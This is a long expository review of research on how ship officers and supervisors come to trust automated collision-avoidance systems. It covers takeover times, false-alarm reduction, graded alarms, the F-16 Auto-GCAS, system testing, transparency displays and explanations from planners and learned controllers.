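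She also can't wait until she is certain, because the COLREGs require her to assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt.

The delays add up if she is responsible for several ships. If three of them give such an alert at once and each check takes 4 minutes, she finishes checking the third just as that ship meets the other vessel. The code recommends that a supervisor of several ships be able to pass some ships' alerts to another workstation, but this helps only if a colleague is free.

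Another approach is to have the ship do something cautious before the supervisor steps in. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes software that, between the alert and the human override, either suggests a single fallback manoeuvre with a brief reason or suggests nothing. The supervisor can still override the manoeuvre at once. If the fallback slowed the ship from 15 knots to 5, for example, the ships would close at 20 knots instead of 30, and the last 4 miles would take 12 minutes instead of 8. A large ship loses speed gradually, so the real gain would be smaller. A false alert would delay the voyage slightly.

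### How long it takes to take over

A supervisor who believes the alert still needs time to understand the traffic. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated this time in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) by asking 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. These calls resemble a takeover on an autonomous ship because, to a captain in the cabin, the ship has been running itself until the call comes.

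On average, the captains thought they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

They also described the most stressful call of their careers. On average, they remembered needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available. If they had spent four minutes doubting the call, they would have had about one minute to spare.

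These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, so they may be too long for a supervisor already at her desk. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* used critical periods of 20 and 60 seconds. In the head-on example, the ships get less than 0.2 miles closer in 20 seconds, but nearly 1.5 miles closer in 2.9 minutes.

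The captains could ask the officer what was going on, though, which made their task easier in that respect than a supervisor's would be. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 of 37 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 found them ineffective. A supervisor who takes over from software has only its alarms and displays to go on at first. How much time to allow her is therefore uncertain, but it should not be an average, because some people need longer. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, so an alert timed for a three-minute response would reach them too late.

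### Acting too late and taking over needlessly

A supervisor who doesn't trust the system may lose time checking a sound warning and act too late. She may also doubt its manoeuvre and take over when the system was handling the encounter well. Song (2025), in *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*, warns that a lack of trust may cause unnecessary interventions.

Too much trust can also make a supervisor intervene late. A supervisor who expects the system to cope may leave an alert alone until the system is plainly failing, and so may take as long to respond as a colleague who spent that time checking. An investigator would need to know what each was doing before intervening to tell which of them distrusted the system.

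Taking over needlessly can be dangerous even when the supervisor is a good navigator. Suppose the ship has begun a turn to starboard, and the officer on the other vessel has seen it and relaxed. The supervisor would rather have slowed down, so she takes control and steers back to the old course. The other officer now has to work out the ship's intended course again, with less room to manoeuvre. If trust is lowest while the ship chooses and carries out its manoeuvre, supervisors may be most tempted to take over when a change of plan is most likely to confuse other vessels' officers.

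How much this matters depends on how good the system is. Suppose it mishandles one encounter in 100, and the supervisor takes over in 90% of those encounters and in 5% of the ones it would have handled well. In 1,000 encounters, she takes over correctly 9 times and needlessly about 50 times. If each correct takeover prevents an accident, she prevents more accidents than she causes as long as fewer than about 18% of the needless takeovers lead to an accident.

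Now suppose the system mishandles only one encounter in 10,000. Over 10,000 encounters, the supervisor makes an average of 0.9 rescues and about 500 needless takeovers. She does more harm than good if more than about one in 550 needless takeovers ends in an accident. "If in doubt, take over" is therefore better advice for the supervisor of a poor system than for the supervisor of a very good one.

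Late responses are fairly easy to measure, since a log can show when the alert came and when the supervisor acted. Needless takeovers are harder to identify because nobody sees what the ship would have done if the supervisor had not intervened. An investigator would have to rerun the encounter in a simulator with the software in control, and the result would depend on how the other simulated vessels behaved.

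## Reducing false alarms

If false alarms drive operators to mute or doubt a system, the most direct remedy is to reduce their number. Sometimes repairs are enough, as on the cruise ship where engineers cut the alarms by almost half. Otherwise, designers can give the system better information or make it slower to sound, though it will then miss more dangers.

### Limits that suit the waters

An officer entering a strait can cut false alarms by lowering her CPA limit. Suppose that over several passages, 10 ships would pass at 0.3 miles, which she considers dangerous, and 100 at 0.7 miles, which she considers safe. The radar's CPA is within 0.3 miles of the true distance 95% of the time, as the current standard requires. If the errors follow a normal curve, their standard deviation is about 0.15 miles.

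With a limit of 0.5 miles, a dangerous ship doesn't set off the alarm if the radar overestimates its CPA by more than 0.2 miles, or 1.33 standard deviations. An error that large happens about 9% of the time. A safe ship sets off the alarm if the radar underestimates its CPA by more than 0.2 miles, which is equally likely. The table gives the results for three limits.

| CPA limit | Dangerous ships missed, out of 10 | False alarms from 100 safe ships |
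|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | 0 | 75 |
| 0.5 miles | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 miles | 5 | fewer than 1 |

Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.5 miles removes 66 false alarms but causes the system to miss one dangerous ship. Lowering it again to 0.3 miles removes only about nine more false alarms and causes four more misses. Some of these misses would be late alarms instead, because the radar may correct its estimate as the ship approaches.

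Motz and colleagues found that crews seldom change their alarm limits, so the system might have to adjust them automatically, using the ship's position and the type of encounter. The passing distances suggested by Baldauf, Benedict and colleagues would give two 150-metre ships a limit of about 0.25 miles when they meet and 0.5 miles when they cross. With those limits, a ship meeting the officer's ship in a channel at 0.35 miles would not set off the alarm, but one crossing at the same distance would.

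However, a limit of 0.25 miles is smaller than the error the standard permits, so limits this tight need more accurate measurements. On the assumptions above, about one ship in ten on an exact collision course would at first appear to be passing outside the 0.25-mile limit.

Reducing the number of alarms may not be enough to make drivers accept a system either. In a field trial described by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, 96 drivers covered 137,000 miles in cars that warned of a collision ahead. Acceptance of the warnings was mixed because of false alarms, but it was not significantly related to how often the warnings came. Perhaps the drivers cared more about which events set off a warning than about how many warnings they received.

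### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion merges data from several instruments, such as radar, AIS and cameras. It can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, which changing the alarm limit alone can't do. If two instruments measure the CPA with the same accuracy and their errors are unrelated, averaging their measurements reduces the standard deviation from 0.15 miles to about 0.11. With the limit at 0.5 miles, the system then misses about 3% of the dangerous ships instead of 9%, and false alarms fall by the same proportion.

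Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring one sensor to confirm another, but the system will then miss more dangerous vessels. Suppose the radar detects 95% of dangerous vessels and gives false alarms in 5% of safe encounters, a camera system detects 90% and gives false alarms in 10%, and their errors are unrelated. If the system alerts only when both sensors detect a danger, false alarms fall from the radar's 5% to 0.5% of safe encounters, but detection falls from 95% to 85.5% of dangerous vessels.

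| Rule for sounding the alarm | Dangers detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 95% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| Either is enough | 99.5% | 14.5% |

Requiring the sensors to agree cuts false alarms to a tenth of those from radar alone, but nearly triples the misses. At sea, the sensors' errors would often be related. A camera detects little in fog, and a small boat may carry no AIS, so the rule would tend to miss the vessels that the officer is also least likely to notice.

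Poor sensor fusion creates its own false alarms, as when the West African alert system showed one aircraft as two. Sensors also cannot detect a turn that a ferry has not yet made. Software that had learned the ferry's usual route could predict the turn and withhold the alarm, but it might then warn too late if the ferry went straight on.

### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

An alarm with a single threshold sounds the same whether a problem is only possible or almost certain. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested alarms that used colours or spoken words to indicate how likely a problem was.

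The very sensitive detector described earlier has a threshold low enough to catch 99 of the 100 dangers in 100,000 encounters, but only 2% of its alarms are true. A designer could keep that threshold for a quiet caution and add a higher one for a loud alarm.

| Signal | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud alarm | 80 | about 90 | nearly half |
| Quiet caution | 19 | about 4,900 | 0.4% |

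The officer now has an alarm worth answering every time. The system misses no more dangers than before, but it warns of 19 of them with a signal that is nearly always false. She will probably learn to ignore that signal, which is still better than ignoring the warnings for all 99 dangers.

In the experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, people did a tracking task while monitoring a display of numbers. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention without necessarily demanding more of it. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a graded alarm with an ordinary one. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied with it more and did better at both tasks. When they could check the raw data, checking harmed their other work only if they had the ordinary alarm.

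Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, by contrast, did no better with a three-level cockpit alert than with a two-level one. Graded alarms also depend on the system's estimate of the danger. A system that calculates risk as if every ship will hold its course would class the ferry as a probable collision and give the officer a loud false alarm every night.

### Telling operators the false-alarm rate

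Telling operators how often the alarm is wrong would be easier than changing it. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this approach with 70 people at Dalhousie University in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Participants looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. In two blocks of 100 images, an automated aid drew a box around anything it classed as a mine.

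The aid classified 83% of the images correctly in both blocks, but its threshold differed between them. At the lower threshold, it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5 of the 50 mines. At the higher one, it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11. Before each block, the researchers told half of the participants whether to expect a false-alarm rate of 24% or 12%.

Informed participants trusted the aid more than uninformed participants did, but they were no better at finding mines. The threshold did not significantly affect either group's trust, but uninformed participants reported more mines when it made the aid report more, even though the number of mines was the same. Informed participants' readiness to report a mine hardly changed.

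It isn't clear that the extra trust was warranted. After some practice, participants got 84% of the images right without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% with it. The script that Knocton and colleagues print also seems to pair the higher false-alarm rate with *fewer* detected mines, although the aid detected more at that setting. If participants heard it that way, the disclosure misled them about the benefit of the extra false alarms.

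A false-alarm rate could mislead a ship's officer too, because 5% sounds reassuring even when danger is so rare that nearly every alarm is false. She would learn more from the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing whether disclosing that figure instead works better.

When danger is rarer, raising the threshold also avoids more false alarms for each extra miss. In the sonar task, the aid missed one more mine for every false alarm it avoided. With one danger in 1,000 encounters, the same change would avoid about 1,000 false alarms for each extra miss.

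### Running a new system silently

A shipping company can spare the crew a new system's early false alarms by running it silently at first. The system records every alarm it would have given while the crew keep using their existing equipment. Engineers compare this record with the ships' actual tracks, then correct faulty connections and adjust the alarm limits before turning on the sound.

The case for reducing early false alarms is mostly theoretical. In the Beta model, an officer who heard false alarms first switched off a system that was usually right. In Sanchez's simulator, younger participants learned the system's weaknesses faster after a faultless start, which is some indirect support. But the first error after such a start also made participants check more, so crews should be told before the system goes live that it will still give false alarms.

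During the silent trial, the new system cannot warn anyone of a real danger, but the crew are no worse off than before it was installed. The greater risk is that engineers will tune the system badly, because they learn far more about false alarms than about misses from the trial.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous and the trial covers 2,000 encounters. The record may contain a hundred false alarms but only about two dangerous encounters. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of dangers, the engineers would need about 59 dangerous encounters with no misses, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. That would require recording about 59,000 encounters. With a shorter record, they can see every false alarm that a higher threshold would remove, but hardly any of the dangers it would miss. They could also test the same settings on simulated dangerous encounters.

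### A system designed not to interfere

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Engineers had fitted six successive warning systems to the United States Air Force's F-16 fighters, according to an article in Air Force Magazine. The systems often annoyed pilots by warning too early, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. Amy Burns, who managed the programme to replace them, said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

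The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), takes control of the aircraft. It projects the flight path over a digital map of the terrain and calculates whether a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it or turn it off.

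*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and last avoid collisions, even though that was the purpose of the project.

To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the designers asked them to fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, in case they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up could still avoid the ground. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers about 370 metres in that time. The designers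 called this interval the nuisance budget, and all the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted pull-up had to fit within it. Burns said the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare.

Intervening this late causes few false alarms, because a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. It also leaves little margin, and the designers did not expect to prevent every crash. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds that had happened before.

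Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and the fact that it used a manoeuvre they knew from training. Two arrows on the display move together as the system gets ready to act, which helped the pilots anticipate when it would act.

Test pilots are unusual users, but *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found broadly the same among operational F-16 pilots in the first year of the study. The pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, which may have protected their trust because a faulty part gave them no reason to doubt the design. However, Ho and colleagues think the arrows could change how pilots fly, and Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might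 use them to fly closer to the ground.

The latest count of aircraft saved comes from Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports her saying that the system, which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force and NASA, has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and that Israel's F-16s will soon have it. The count may be old, because Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures and describes plans for 2020 as still to come. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Air Force credited the technology in 2022 with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

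These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, but they do not show how much of its success comes from avoiding false alarms, because the designers removed most of the early warnings and stopped relying on the pilot to respond at the same time. The second change matters when a pilot is unconscious and cannot act on any warning.

Ship designers can't simply copy the late intervention. The ground doesn't move and a fighter can pull up within seconds, but a large ship needs minutes to get clear of another vessel, which may turn in that time. The COLREGs also call for early action that other ships can easily notice.

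Ship designers could use the same method to find how early an alarm can sound. Officers in a simulator could mark when an alarm would no longer seem too early, and designers could compare that with the last moment at which an alarm would still leave time to turn. An alarm between those two moments would be both acceptable to officers and useful. In some waters, the last useful moment may come while officers still find the alarm premature. No setting could then meet both requirements, and the crew would have to accept some false alarms.

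### Testing before release

An officer can't judge a new system's reliability from a few weeks of use, so she depends partly on those who tested it. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, examine the tester's part. They work for DNV, a classification society based in Norway, and describe an automated procedure for testing navigation software:

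1. A program generates an encounter, with the positions, courses and speeds of the ships.
2. The navigation software handles the encounter in a simulator.
3. Another program scores the result, for example against the COLREGs.
4. The first program uses the score to generate new encounters where the software seems weak.

Human testers set up the process, check individual results and try cases they know to be difficult, such as past accidents. In doing so, they learn what the software can and cannot do, and form their own view of how far to trust it.

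Vasanthan and colleagues identify several obstacles to testing. There are too many possible encounters to test them all, and some that matter may occur only once in a hundred years. Terms in the COLREGs such as "ample time" are hard to turn into a score. Manufacturers will update the software after approval, and current rules don't explicitly require new software tests when they do. An update could change how often the alarm sounds, so a crew who had learned when to trust the old version's alarms would have to learn again.

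DNV also has a set of 55 benchmark encounters. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) describes how the Dutch research institute MARIN used them to test a navigation system from Robosys. The encounters include meeting, crossing and overtaking one or more other vessels. MARIN scored how well the software avoided collisions, obeyed the COLREGs and returned to its task afterwards. It also used other scenarios, including fishing vessels and dense traffic based on AIS records. The article, which relies on information from Robosys, gives no scores and does not mention alarms.

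Benchmarks of this kind reveal little about false alarms in daily use. Nearly every test begins with an encounter that calls for a decision, whereas most ships an officer meets pass safely without the officer having to make one. A system could handle all 55 encounters perfectly and still sound an alarm for every ferry and rain shower on an ordinary night. The simulated ship is also likely to have correct settings and working sensors, while a newly equipped ship may not.

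Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final test flight over deserts, peaks and canyons, in which the pilot flew low to see whether Auto-GCAS would pull up without cause. It did not, even when he flew low enough to kick up dust. To check a ship's system for false alarms, testers could replay several weeks of ordinary traffic, including rain and harbour approaches, and count the alarms per watch and the share that required action.

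## Explaining the system's reasoning

Even a well-tuned system will give some false alarms and some advice that an officer would not have chosen herself. If she knows the reasons for them, she may be less likely to stop using it.

### Telling people why an aid might err

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues tested this idea in three studies with students at Cameron University. An automated aid helped the students decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. Students who got this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

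An explanation could raise trust in two ways. An officer who learns that heavy rain causes false alarms can discount alarms in heavy rain and keep responding to them in clear weather. Her trust becomes more specific, in Lee and See's sense, and better matched to the system's reliability. But the explanation may also just make the errors seem excusable, so that she trusts the alarm more in all weather.

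The unwarranted reliance suggests that the second effect occurred in at least some of the students. The sonar-image experiment also suggests this effect, since people who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more but were no better at finding mines.

### Layers of transparency

Transparency means showing what a system perceives and plans to do, while explanation means giving the reason it chose one action over another. The two overlap in practice because a transparent display often shows some of the reasoning.

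Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a display that explains the system's reasoning to people who supervise autonomous ships. They began with the four functions that automation can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They put the decision first and worked backwards, because a supervisor needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision before looking into how it reached its plan.

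| Layer | What it adds to the radar screen |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next change of course or speed, and whether the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | The ships that pose the greatest risk, the type of encounter, and where own ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Input | An identifier and a ship type for every target, and the state of the sensors |

These layers would help the officer whose planner told her to slow down because of a faint echo. The first layer would show only that the ship is about to slow. The second would mark the echo as a collision risk, so she would know where to look. The third might show that the target has no name or ship type, which means the planner is reacting to radar alone. She still could not tell from the screen whether the echo was a fishing boat or a rain shower, but she could check with binoculars.

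Van de Merwe and colleagues warn that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor. They based the layers on an analysis of navigators' tasks, and two licensed navigators checked the final design by saying aloud how they thought the system would solve each encounter.

### What navigators gained from the layers

The same research group then tested how well people understood such a system, mainly by measuring their situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on around them. Researchers usually divide situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next.

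In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, each showing a different amount of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

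Navigators had better situation awareness when the display was more transparent, and their workload did not rise. However, they took longer to understand the system's decision when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, added to their workload and slowed them down, whatever the display showed. The exception was their understanding of the system's reasoning (the second level of awareness), which improved with more transparency even in complex traffic.

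The unchanged workload may be less reassuring than it seems, because people may not feel busier if they can take longer to read a display. A supervisor does not always have that extra time when a ship is approaching fast, and Van de Merwe and colleagues themselves advise caution where time is short.

A Norwegian experiment had less consistent results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested transparency layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness. Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

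*Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a set of slides on the same design work, reports better performance with the layers and better predictions, and calls the system's own projection the most important information. The slides also list a failure to intervene when it was necessary. A clear picture of the plan may tempt people to watch it unfold. This could look like success on a trust questionnaire without making the supervisor any readier to stop a bad manoeuvre.

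Transparency may also help less as automation takes over more of the work. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments on plant automation in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and people performed better when it was transparent. In the third, it carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the experiment did not find the same benefit. An autonomous ship is more like the third case, because its software carries out a complete manoeuvre.

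### Comparing a manoeuvre with an alternative

An officer who disagrees with a planner usually has another manoeuvre in mind, and wants to know why the planner did not choose that one. An answer to this question is called a contrastive explanation. The method that Jose and colleagues developed for their planner has four steps:

1. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost, as usual.
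2. The software selects two alternatives. One is to keep to the original route. The other is the cheapest manoeuvre of a kind that an officer might prefer, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed.
3. For each alternative, the software compares the costs objective by objective, and finds the objective on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage.
4. It converts that objective into something a navigator can use, such as a passing distance or the number of a COLREGs rule, and inserts it into a ready-made sentence.

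The advantage in the third step is a subtraction:

advantage on an objective = cost of the alternative − cost of the chosen manoeuvre

The software also simulates the encounter ahead of time, in five-second steps, until the planner first departs from the route, so the officer sees the reason for a manoeuvre before the ship starts it.

In the example with the faint echo, the planner recommended slowing down, while the officer wanted to turn to starboard. Slowing down had a collision cost of 10, compared with 60 for the turn, but a higher cost for deviating from the route, at 25 compared with 15. The display would therefore give collision risk as the reason, for instance by stating how much farther the ship would stay from the echo. The officer would learn that the advice depended on a target she had not considered.

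However, the method selects only objectives on which the chosen manoeuvre is better, so the officer never sees what her own plan does better. She also doesn't see how close the decision was. If slowing down had scored only one point higher, the main reason shown would still have been collision risk. Showing the alternative's main advantage and the two totals would solve both problems, but would give her more to read.

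The four officers who tried these explanations each watched four videos of a small, fast boat meeting other vessels in calm conditions. The boat met one other vessel in two of the videos and more than one in the other two. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the planner's proposal.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the encounter with two oncoming ships described earlier, where only one officer accepted the proposal. One participant said that seeing the alternative had made the proposal easier to accept.

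The officers rated the explanations favourably overall, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested extra workload. One officer paid little attention to the reasons in a simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought reasons could help people react faster when several ships were involved.

Every officer saw explanations in every video, so the study cannot show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision. The planner also had perfect information about the other vessels' positions, so no officer had to judge a plausible explanation based on a false echo. Jose and colleagues add that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

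Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One objected to comparisons with slowing down, because ships rarely reduce speed to avoid a collision. A comparison with a manoeuvre that the officer would never consider does not answer her question.

Jose and colleagues suggest that supervisors could ask for an explanation when they want one. This would spare them needless reading in simple traffic, but an officer who has already dismissed the system is unlikely to ask.

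In an experiment on people working with a software agent, Daronnat (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect than prescriptive ones. If the same is true on a ship's bridge, an officer might respond better to "vessel ahead, passing at 0.2 miles" than to an instruction to slow down.

### Explaining a controller that has learned to steer

Jose and colleagues could extract a reason from their planner because its designers had given it a list of costs. Software trained by reinforcement learning has no such list when it steers. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, where it receives a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones. Its choices depend on many learned values that an officer cannot interpret.

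Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built a controller of this kind with two neural networks. One, the actor, sets the rudder. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. A critic normally produces a single number for the whole situation, but theirs produces several and adds them up:

total value = value for reaching the destination + one value for each other ship

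A low value for a ship means the critic rates it as dangerous, so a display can colour each ship by its danger.

A ship can be dangerous without being the reason for a turn. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore gave the actor an attention mechanism, which weights each ship by its influence on the steering. The weights add up to 1, so they show only how much each ship matters relative to the others. In one simulation, an overtaking ship received nearly all the attention after the other ships had passed, although it posed little danger. So they multiplied each ship's attention by its danger and called the result the intention.

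A later version multiplies attention by the *change* in danger from the chosen action, according to a Japanese press release from Osaka Metropolitan University. On a poster, Yoshioka calculates this change by comparing the chosen action with the worst one available for that ship. The table uses invented numbers for a turn to starboard.

| Other ship | Danger | Danger avoided by the turn | Attention | Intention |
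|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from starboard | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Oncoming | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Overtaking | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The crossing and oncoming ships are almost equally dangerous, but according to the intention scores, the turn is a response to the crossing ship. Yoshioka's poster describes a simulated encounter with the same pattern.

These scores are less certain to give the real reason for a turn. Jose and colleagues' planner explains each manoeuvre using the costs that decided it. In the learned controller, the critic trains the actor but does not set the rudder, so the danger scores could look sensible while the actor responds to something else.

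Yoshioka and Hashimoto also tried a second method, which measured how much the chosen action improved the critic's values compared with sailing straight on. In the same encounter, the two methods agreed at around ten minutes but followed different trends between about three and eight minutes, so an officer who saw both would not know which to believe.

An officer would also expect an explanation to include the rule the controller was following. The scores can show which ship it turned for, but not which rule it was following, because the controller was rewarded for heading for its destination and keeping other ships out of a zone around its own, and no reward referred to the COLREGs.

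Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested the controller only in simulation, with up to six other ships. They conclude that seafarers can understand its explanations, but Yoshioka's poster lists an assessment by seafarers as future work. Hashimoto hopes that explaining the basis for the software's judgements will earn the trust of maritime workers, according to a news item from Osaka Metropolitan University.

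### When a reason supports the wrong manoeuvre

Research on autonomous ships gives limited support to the idea that explanations increase trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and concludes that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust. The effect on trust depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, how well it supports the task and what people's training has led them to expect. The review also cites a complaint that most guidelines on trust and transparency are based on subjective experience instead of experiments.

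An explanation can be useful even if it has only a weak effect on trust, because it should make an officer more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. A merely persuasive explanation makes her more likely to accept both. For example, if she learns that the planner's advice assumes the ferry will sail straight past the buoy where it usually turns, she should trust that advice less.

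In the earlier example, the officer chose correctly 90% of the time and the planner 95%. When they disagree, the planner is right about 68 times in 100 and the officer about 32. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Good advice accepted, out of 68 | Bad advice accepted, out of 32 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: she accepts 40% of all advice | 27 | 13 | 46 |
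| Persuasive: she accepts 80% of all advice | 54 | 26 | 61 |
| Useful: she accepts 80% of good advice and 20% of bad | 54 | 6 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation still improves the operator's decisions, because this planner is better than she is. But it also doubles how often she gives up a sound plan for a bad one. If the planner were right only 80% of the time, the same rise in acceptance would mean she decided correctly 38 times out of 100 instead of 54.

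Officers would accept good advice equally often whether its explanation was useful or merely persuasive. To tell the difference, researchers have to include some bad advice and count how often people follow it. Half of the routes suggested to the Norwegian students who supervised eight simulated ships were poor, but the students saw no reasons for the routes. Repeating that experiment with and without explanations would show whether the explanations helped people judge the routes or only persuaded them to accept them.

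A reason can mislead even when it accurately describes the planner's calculation. Suppose the system advises slowing down because "slowing down keeps the ship farther from the target," but the target is a faint radar echo from rain. The reason is still accurate, and it sounds as convincing as it would if the echo were from a boat. The officer needs to see the evidence that the target is real, such as whether a camera or AIS has also detected it, and that takes more of her time.

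### Time to read, and alarms that are still false

In the head-on encounter described earlier, the ships close at half a mile a minute, so they come a quarter of a mile closer while an officer spends 30 seconds reading an explanation. This is worthwhile if the explanation saves her a four-minute check. If she makes the check anyway, she is worse off than without the explanation.

Zhang and colleagues propose a system that would adjust its explanations to the circumstances. It would estimate how busy the operator is from signs such as slow responses, and combine this with the traffic, the weather and the state of the ship. It would then choose among a brief overview, a fuller reason, a statement of uncertainty, a list of alternatives, or instructions for an emergency takeover. The proposal addresses the right problem, because operators most need reasons in complex encounters, when they have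 the least time to read them. But distrust can also slow an operator's responses. If the system mistook distrust for overload, it would give less explanation to an operator who wanted more.

Explanations can make false alarms quicker to dismiss. If 2% of alarms are true, an officer checks an average of 50 alarms for each true one. A one-line reason that cut each check from 30 seconds to 10 would reduce the total from 25 minutes to about eight. Under the decision rule described earlier, the shorter check might be worth making where the longer one was not.

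Even with explanations, the system would still interrupt the operator with 49 false alarms for every true one, and the reason given for the true alarm might look much like the others. If every alarm comes with the line "vessel predicted to pass at 0.4 miles", she will learn to ignore the line along with the sound. Reasons help her only if they differ between true and false alarms, and software that could reliably detect that difference could withhold many of the false alarms.

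### Whether reasons help trust recover

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation restores trust after early errors. Dzindolet and colleagues come closest, but their result concerns whether people lose trust after seeing errors, not whether people who have already given up on an aid return to it once they know what went wrong. In the maritime experiments, researchers measured understanding, opinions or immediate decisions, and did not follow anyone through early errors and then a period of good performance.

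The ratings Sanchez collected suggest that trust can recover by itself once the errors stop, so a study of whether explanations restore trust would need a comparison group that receives none.

An experiment could give one group of operators a reason after each early false alarm and give another group the same alarms without reasons. Both groups would then use the system while it performed well, with a few false alarms near the end to identify anyone who trusted it too much. The researchers would compare how often and how quickly each group responded to true and false alarms.

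Participants should also be free to mute the system, as officers do at sea. An officer who no longer looks at the alarms won't read the reasons that come with them. Someone might have to explain the early errors to her in person, or the crew might have to learn which errors are likely before the system is first switched on.
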